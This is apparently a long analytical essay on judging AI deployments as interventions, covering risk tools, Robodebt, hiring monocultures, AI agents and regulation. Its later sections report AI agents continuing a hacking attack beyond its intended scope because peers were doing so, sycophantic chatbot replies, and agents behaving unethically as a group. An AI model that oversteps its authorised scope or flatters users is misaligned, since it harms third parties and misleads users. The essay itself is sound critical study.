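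Liu and colleagues raise a different worry about scarce help. A prediction tool may make the best of a small budget, but an institution might achieve more by enlarging the budget. The tool may also make cuts look respectable. The first claim is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a city has 100 housing vouchers for 1,000 families at risk of eviction. The vouchers prevent 40 evictions if the city assigns them by lottery and 60 if it uses a model. If the model costs $500,000 a year and a voucher costs $10,000, the city could buy 50 more vouchers instead. A lottery for 150 vouchers would also prevent 60 evictions, so the model would do no better than the extra vouchers. If the model cost $100,000, it would be the better purchase. Either way, at least 850 families would get no voucher.

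Scoring tools may excuse scarcity, because officials who can say that help goes to those who need it most may feel less political pressure to ask for more money. The tools could also increase that pressure, since anyone campaigning for a bigger budget could use a list of 900 families whom the city assessed and then turned away. The claim that tools excuse scarcity is reasonable but speculative until researchers compare housing budgets in cities that adopted a scoring tool with budgets in similar cities that didn't.

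### When nobody's decision caused the harm

The last objection is about blame. People are usually responsible for a harm if one of their decisions caused it. But in a complex system, harm can come from the interaction of many decisions, none of which would have been harmful alone. If deployed models cause harm in this way, it seems that nobody is responsible for it.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that harms from AI are often emergent, arising from interactions between models, data practices, institutional incentives and users, "none of which may be problematic in isolation". It recommends causal analysis to help design better policies, "not for retrospective blame". This comes close to supplying the premises for concluding that nobody is responsible. Paz doesn't draw that conclusion, and worries that regulation may push harm to places with less accountability. But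 an official whose software had hurt people could use the paper's vocabulary to deflect blame.

Such harm might arise even when everyone involved acts fairly reasonably. In a simple example, a vendor retrains a county's risk tool, which becomes slightly more accurate but now labels 15 per cent of defendants high risk instead of 10 per cent. A clerk installs it as a routine update, and judges go on jailing 80 per cent of the people with that label. If the county has 1,000 defendants a month and judges would have released the newly labelled ones, 40 more people now go to jail each month.

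### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Inquiries have assigned responsibility in cases where many people contributed to the harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. Averaging makes it look as if she earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported earning nothing, and the government then demands that she repay benefits.

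The royal commission into the Robodebt scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". According to QLS Proctor, Holmes found it remarkable how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was lawful. SBS's *'Crude and cruel': Robodebt royal commission recommends criminal charges* reports that the commission thought the government should have scrapped or drastically changed the scheme in 2017, once its "probable illegality" was clear.

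The commission also found that a former head of the Department of Human Services had fallen short in her obligations, according to the Goulburn Post. In a sealed chapter, it recommended that the authorities consider civil and criminal action against people it named. Parts of the report went to bodies including the federal police and the National Anti-Corruption Commission (The New Daily, 2023). The referrals mean that Holmes thought particular people should have to account for their conduct, though a referral is not a finding of guilt.

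Holmes could do this without finding one person who caused all the debts. An inquiry can ask what each official had a duty to check, what they knew and what they had the power to stop. Warnings matter because they help establish what officials knew. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, Wilkie (2023) recalls warning ministers and the Ombudsman as a member of parliament as early as 2016. An official who receives a credible warning and could stop a scheme is responsible for letting it continue, even if somebody else designed it.

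Robodebt was in some respects easy to investigate. Its income averaging required only division, so anyone could check the calculation by hand. It didn't need a trained model, although Information Age's *Crude and cruel* treats it as a warning about artificial intelligence as well as automation. The scheme was also unlawful, which gave the commission a clear standard to judge it by. A learned model that gradually changes how judges behave would be much harder to investigate.

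The Dutch childcare benefits scandal comes closer to that case because it did involve a predictive model. According to Wang and colleagues, the Netherlands began using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud in 2013, and 30,000 parents faced wrongful accusations and debts of up to hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions rested on incorrect data, and the parents had no effective way to challenge them.

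A risk model can affect whom officials investigate, but it doesn't explain why they demanded such large sums from the parents. Those had more to do with a policy of reclaiming a whole year's benefit over small errors. A better model might have selected different parents, but they would have faced the same harsh rule. When Wang and colleagues write that the algorithm accused the parents, they leave out much of what officials did. The Dutch parliamentary inquiry's report of December 2020, titled "Unprecedented Injustice" in translation, criticised the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority.

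The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. Ministers accept this kind of political responsibility because of their office, whether or not they personally made the mistake, so it can apply even to harm that is truly emergent. It can also have little effect on their careers, as when Mark Rutte, the prime minister who resigned, went on to lead the next government.

### Duties instead of a single cause

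Engineers who study accidents in aircraft and chemical plants have long dealt with harm that has no single cause. Nancy Leveson of MIT argues that safety is an emergent property of a whole system, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. Roel Dobbe, a Dutch researcher, has applied this work to AI. Because no component can guarantee safety, Leveson and Dobbe want organisations to give particular people the job of controlling how the components interact.

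One standard precaution is to require a review before any significant change to an automated function. In the county with the updated risk tool, the duties might look like this:

| Who | Duty | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Warn the county if an update changes how many people get each label | How both versions score the same recent cases |
| Court administrator | Refuse the update until someone has estimated its effect on detention | The vendor's comparison and the current detention rate |
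| Judge | Give a reason for each detention besides the label | The facts behind the score |
| County board | Suspend the tool if detentions rise past an agreed limit | Monthly figures and the results of appeals |

If the administrator skips the review, she is responsible for that, even though the vendor's update and the judges' habits also helped put 40 more people in jail. If the county never assigned the review to anyone, the board that approved the tool is responsible for the omission.

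Leveson is wary of blame because people who fear it hide their mistakes, and investigators stop looking once they find a culprit. Paz's preference for design over blame is sensible for the same reasons. But someone who has paid a debt she didn't owe may want more than an improved procedure. An inquiry can address both procedures and individual responsibility, as the Robodebt commission did when it made 57 recommendations and referred individuals to the authorities.

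Some harm will remain that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented. It would be unfair to punish anyone for it, but the county can still compensate the people it jailed, just as a company may have to pay for damage from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The objection is therefore right that not every harm has a culprit, but that doesn't rule out making somebody answer for such harm.

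Complexity can increase an institution's responsibility. Rittel and Webber thought planners have "no right to be wrong", because they are liable for how their actions affect other people. A county that believes its courts are a complex adaptive system has good reason to expect surprises when it installs a risk-assessment tool. If it then fails to monitor detentions, it can't excuse itself by saying the system was too complex to predict.

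## General-purpose models and AI agents

A county that buys a risk tool for its courts can say what the tool is for, who will use it and what its judges did before. Nobody can say all of this about a general assistant such as ChatGPT, because the same model may write a cover letter, explain a blood test and rank job applicants. More than a billion people now use AI products of some kind. We have to specify which deployment we mean before we can ask whether it is a good intervention.

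### The release, the update, the adoption or the conversation

The release of a new model is the obvious candidate for an intervention and the hardest to evaluate. A model has so many uses that an average effect across them would not describe any of them, which is the consistency problem on a much larger scale. The baseline is also hard to define. If one company had held its model back, many of its users would probably have turned to a rival's, so the release may have changed very little. The combined effect of all the companies' releases may be large, but it did not result from any single decision.

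An update is easier to define. The company can give the new version to a random half of its users and compare the two halves, although this won't capture effects on other people, such as rival applicants for the same job. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) notes that companies retrain their largest models only at long intervals because training is expensive, but can change a model's hidden instructions quickly. Either kind of change can reach a court, a clinic and an employer on the same day, without any of them choosing it.

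The original view applies almost unchanged when a single firm adopts a general-purpose model. For example, when an employer starts screening applicants with a language model, there is a specific decision, a group of people it affects, and a previous screening method to compare the model with.

A conversation is the easiest of the four to randomise, and researchers have found effects at that level. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 *Science* study by Cheng and others on sycophantic replies, which flatter users or side with them. Such replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel, but also made them trust and prefer the AI more. A company that chose between two updates by which one users liked could therefore pick the one that does them more harm. The interventionist view is right here that the company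 should measure how the replies affect users' quarrels.

### Like a market or a bureaucracy

The view is much less useful for understanding changes that nobody decided to make. For those, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to print, markets and bureaucracies instead. A market price condenses how people make and use a product into one number, which buyers can act on without knowing the details. Bureaucracies do something similar with categories and statistics. On this account, a large model summarizes an enormous body of human writing and pictures, and lets people rearrange and imitate them. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing indirectly on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

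Every such summary leaves things out. Large models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. People also compete to exploit what a summary omits. The Knight essay gives the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where broad grades let buyers trade without inspecting the grain. The owners of the grain elevators mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell the lot at a higher grade, at the farmers' expense. According to the essay, officials would behave similarly. If senior officials in China judged their juniors by reports from a language model, the juniors could write internal documents designed to influence the reports.

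Which description is better depends on the question. A school district deciding whether to buy an assistant for its teachers would learn little from comparing it with the printing press, and more from comparing schools that have the assistant with schools that don't. But if most pupils in a country learn to write with the help of the same few models, no unaffected schools are left to compare, and the history of earlier technologies may be the best evidence available. The two descriptions also suggest different remedies. An intervention can be withdrawn, but societies kept print and banks and created libel law and deposit insurance to limit the harm they could do. Farrell and colleagues stress that such institutions took sustained political effort.

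The historical comparison is weak in that it supports opposite forecasts. Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make life more uniform, while John Stuart Mill thought trade would expose people to other ways of living. Farrell and colleagues ask whether large models will homogenise culture or fragment it, and leave the question open.

They also deny that large models are agents, but this part of the argument is out of date. Developers now connect the models to browsers, email and programming tools, and set them to work on long tasks with little supervision. An evaluator can treat such a system as an agent because what it does next depends on what other people and programs have just done, whether or not it has goals in the way a person does.

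### When the deployed thing adapts

Martin and colleagues define an agent so broadly that a thermostat counts, so calling an AI system an agent in their sense is not very informative. Their idea of precepts, the internal rules that drive an agent, is more useful because it helps us examine which rules can change and how fast. In a pretrial tool, the precepts stay the same until somebody retrains it. An AI agent has several layers of precepts. Its trained parameters rarely change, its instructions change whenever the developer or employer edits them, and the notes and messages it collects while working can alter its behaviour within minutes. An AI agent is an artifact because a company made it, and it is also an agent in Holland's stricter sense to the extent that it revises its own rules in response to others.

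Suppose a court uses an AI agent to reschedule hearings, and in tests it grants 10 per cent of requests for a postponement. Once it is in use, the lawyers' software finds that requests mentioning childcare usually succeed. Soon most requests mention childcare, and the agent grants 25 per cent. Lawyers could game a fixed formula in the same way. But if the agent also keeps notes on which lawyers have misled it and becomes stricter with them, both sides are adapting, and the rate in six months may depend on which side adapted first.

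The county could run last year's cases through its risk tool to see exactly what scores they would have received, but the court can't test its scheduling agent that way because last year's lawyers were not responding to it. A test result for an agent therefore holds only for the people and programs it met in the test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment by Bajaj and others in which changing the order in which agents interacted could substantially change the group's decision, even with identical models and instructions. The paper also describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack went beyond what anyone had intended but carried on, and one gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

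An evaluator should test an agent's whole policy, as with a regularly retrained model. The policy includes the model, its permissions, its memory and its update schedule. The evaluator should test it among several different populations of people and agents, then repeat the test with more of them. The organisations that build and deploy the agent remain responsible for this testing, however much the agent adapts.

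AI agents are easier to study than judges in one respect. An evaluator can save a copy of an agent, run it through the same situation a thousand times, and change one message to see what difference it makes. Such repeated testing removes some of the difficulty that Törnberg saw in studying societies. The difficulty remains for the people around the agent, because they can't be copied and will have learned something from the first run before the second begins.

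Much of the writing on large groups of agents still relies on imagined cases. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes two, an electricity grid and a welfare system. In the grid case, trading agents might all buy and sell at once, or keep prices high without agreeing to. Such scenarios can help engineers decide what to test, but they don't show how likely the failures are.

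### The same applicants, rejected everywhere

The best field evidence on many systems acting together comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people. Applicants played online games, and a model recommended them or not based on how closely their play resembled that of people already in the job. Pymetrics used 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model, but the researchers found only 42 models that served more than one employer. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days.

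The models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications on average. If each position had rejected that share independently, about 3 per cent of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all four, and fewer than 2 in 10,000 of those who applied to ten would have been rejected from all ten. The actual figures were 10 per cent and 4 per cent. My calculation ignores differences between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for them and still found more people rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce.

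An audit of one employer would not reveal whether other employers reject the same people. Suppose ten employers each reject 40 of the same 100 applicants. If they choose independently, it is very unlikely that anyone is rejected by all ten, but if they all reject the same people, 40 applicants are rejected by all ten. Each employer's rejection rate is 40% in both cases.

It is less certain how much of the pattern comes from sharing a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Kline and others, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, total rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. But Kline and others designed their applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a weak one might fail everywhere even if every employer used its own method.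 Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicant quality.

They also had pymetrics run 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But people don't apply for every kind of job. Among the positions each applicant might plausibly have tried, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

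Employers that buy different language models may still reject the same applicants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had selected applicants independently. However, all the firms had the same vacancy, so some of the shared rejections were probably correct.

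Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the source of such agreement. They had ten models choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations, testing each model before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training made the models better at choosing by qualifications, but it also raised the share of candidates whom the models consistently rejected from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Among the assistants, that share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups, mainly because the assistants favoured younger candidates. All ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the figures may differ for the largest models.

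Researchers also disagree about whether shared judgements are bad overall. Kim and colleagues cite work by Peng and Garg, who argue that about as many people get jobs with or without shared judgements, and that applicants with several offers gain more choice. The total number of hires could therefore stay the same while the same people are always left out. As with the runaway police patrols, none of this requires anyone to adapt, so it is a reason to evaluate systems together but not evidence of a complex adaptive system.

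### A bias that people learned from a machine

Evidence that people change their own judgement comes from laboratory experiments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of them with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people gave that answer 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on these answers classified groups as more sad 65 per cent of the time.

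New participants then judged 300 groups of faces, each time giving their own answer before seeing the network's. Before they had seen any of the network's answers, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. During the 300 judgements, the share of "more sad" among their own first answers rose to 56.3 per cent on average and 61.4 per cent in the last block. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such rise. An accurate AI improved people's judgement.

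The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3 per cent bias, it reproduced the 3 per cent. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, its output was "more sad" every time. Cleaner data would therefore weaken this loop. The experiment also stopped before completing a second cycle, since the researchers did not train a new network on the altered judgements. Judging faces at a glance, with nothing at stake, is also very different from asking an assistant for advice about a marriage.

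### Rules that developers adapt to

A law on AI is also an intervention, and the companies it covers can respond. In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) argues that firms reorganise their systems to stay below regulatory thresholds, and that regulators should consider how a rule will change behaviour as well as how risky a product is. Paz relies heavily on an analogy with students who adapt to university rules, which shows that such responses are possible but not how large they are.

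New York City's law on hiring algorithms, passed in 2021, is a more direct example. Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that it has had limited effect because employers can decide whether it covers them. They also note that official guidance appears to let a vendor's auditor pool data from many employers. In the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants across all positions. The ratio of 0.90 is above the 0.8 threshold below which American regulators may suspect discrimination. But when positions were examined separately, 10.6 per cent fell below that threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. A good lawyer might have foreseen the problems with employer discretion and pooled data without any theory of complex systems.

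*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) draws three principles from complex systems theory. Regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale. Their institutions should keep adapting to new information. They should also set risk thresholds that let them act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from safety tests.

Of these principles, the one about timing draws most on complexity science. Suppose a fault affects 10 connected systems, each affected system costs $10,000, and a safeguard that would stop the fault costs $100,000 a week. If the fault reaches 10 more systems a week, waiting eight weeks for better evidence saves $800,000 on the safeguard but adds $800,000 in damage. If the number of affected systems doubles every week, waiting adds $25.5 million in damage, and acting at once is worthwhile even if the chance of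 such a spread is only about 4 per cent. The idea of doubling comes from the study of connected systems, and the rest is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A biased hiring model doesn't multiply in this way, so the argument gives no special reason to act quickly against one.

Kolt and colleagues assume that the drawbacks of early action are usually modest and add up without compounding. But if interventions in complex systems have surprising effects, early regulation should have them too, so both haste and delay can be dangerous. A strict rule might push users towards models with no safeguards, or give the largest companies a lead that lasts for decades.

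Adapting rules to new information is mostly good administration, though complexity is a further reason to expect that the first version of a rule will stop working. Frameworks that are easy to change can also be easy to revoke. Kolt and colleagues list the American executive order on AI of October 2023 among the frameworks that can change, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Complexity science also doesn't settle who should adapt the rules. *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* favours many overlapping institutions over one central authority. This arrangement may be more robust, but it could make acting fast and at scale harder.

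Acting on incomplete evidence is ordinary caution. Complexity science adds advice on which evidence to collect first, namely how tightly systems are connected and how fast a failure could spread between them. Kolt and colleagues leave the thresholds to later work, so a regulator still has to choose them.

### Is an aligned model enough?

Developers put much of their safety effort into alignment, which means getting an AI system to act in line with human intentions or values. Großmann argues that alignment would not be enough even if it worked. AI systems change the environment they act in, and small changes can push a society over a threshold. For example, technical help that looks harmless can let a hacking group attack a target it would otherwise have given up on. Widespread use may also change the values by which people judge the systems, and individually aligned agents may behave badly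 as a group.

The last step is the weakest because, as Großmann concedes, none of the cited studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. In one study, models trained to follow the ethical principles of Anthropic's Claude did better at business goals but worse on ethics when they worked as an organisation. In another, an agent counted as aligned if it stuck to its own default opinion, and pressure to conform could drive the whole group to the opposite opinion. The studies' results are equally consistent with agents that had faults all along, which appeared only when the agents interacted.

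Großmann's example of a changing environment, the runaway feedback loop in police patrols, has a similar problem. Ensign and colleagues showed that the department could correct the loop by reweighting its own data. A system designed to serve the department's real purpose would include that correction, so the example shows a badly designed system rather than a well-aligned one that failed. If alignment were defined broadly enough to cover every consequence, "an aligned system is safe" would be true by definition and wouldn't help anyone test a model.

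Researchers could test the disputed step by first showing each agent, on its own, a record of what the other agents had done, and checking whether it still behaved acceptably. If it copied their misconduct, as the agents in the hacking incident seem to have done, the fault would lie at least partly in the individual agent, and better alignment might fix it. If every agent passed this test and the group still caused harm, Großmann would have the evidence the argument now lacks.
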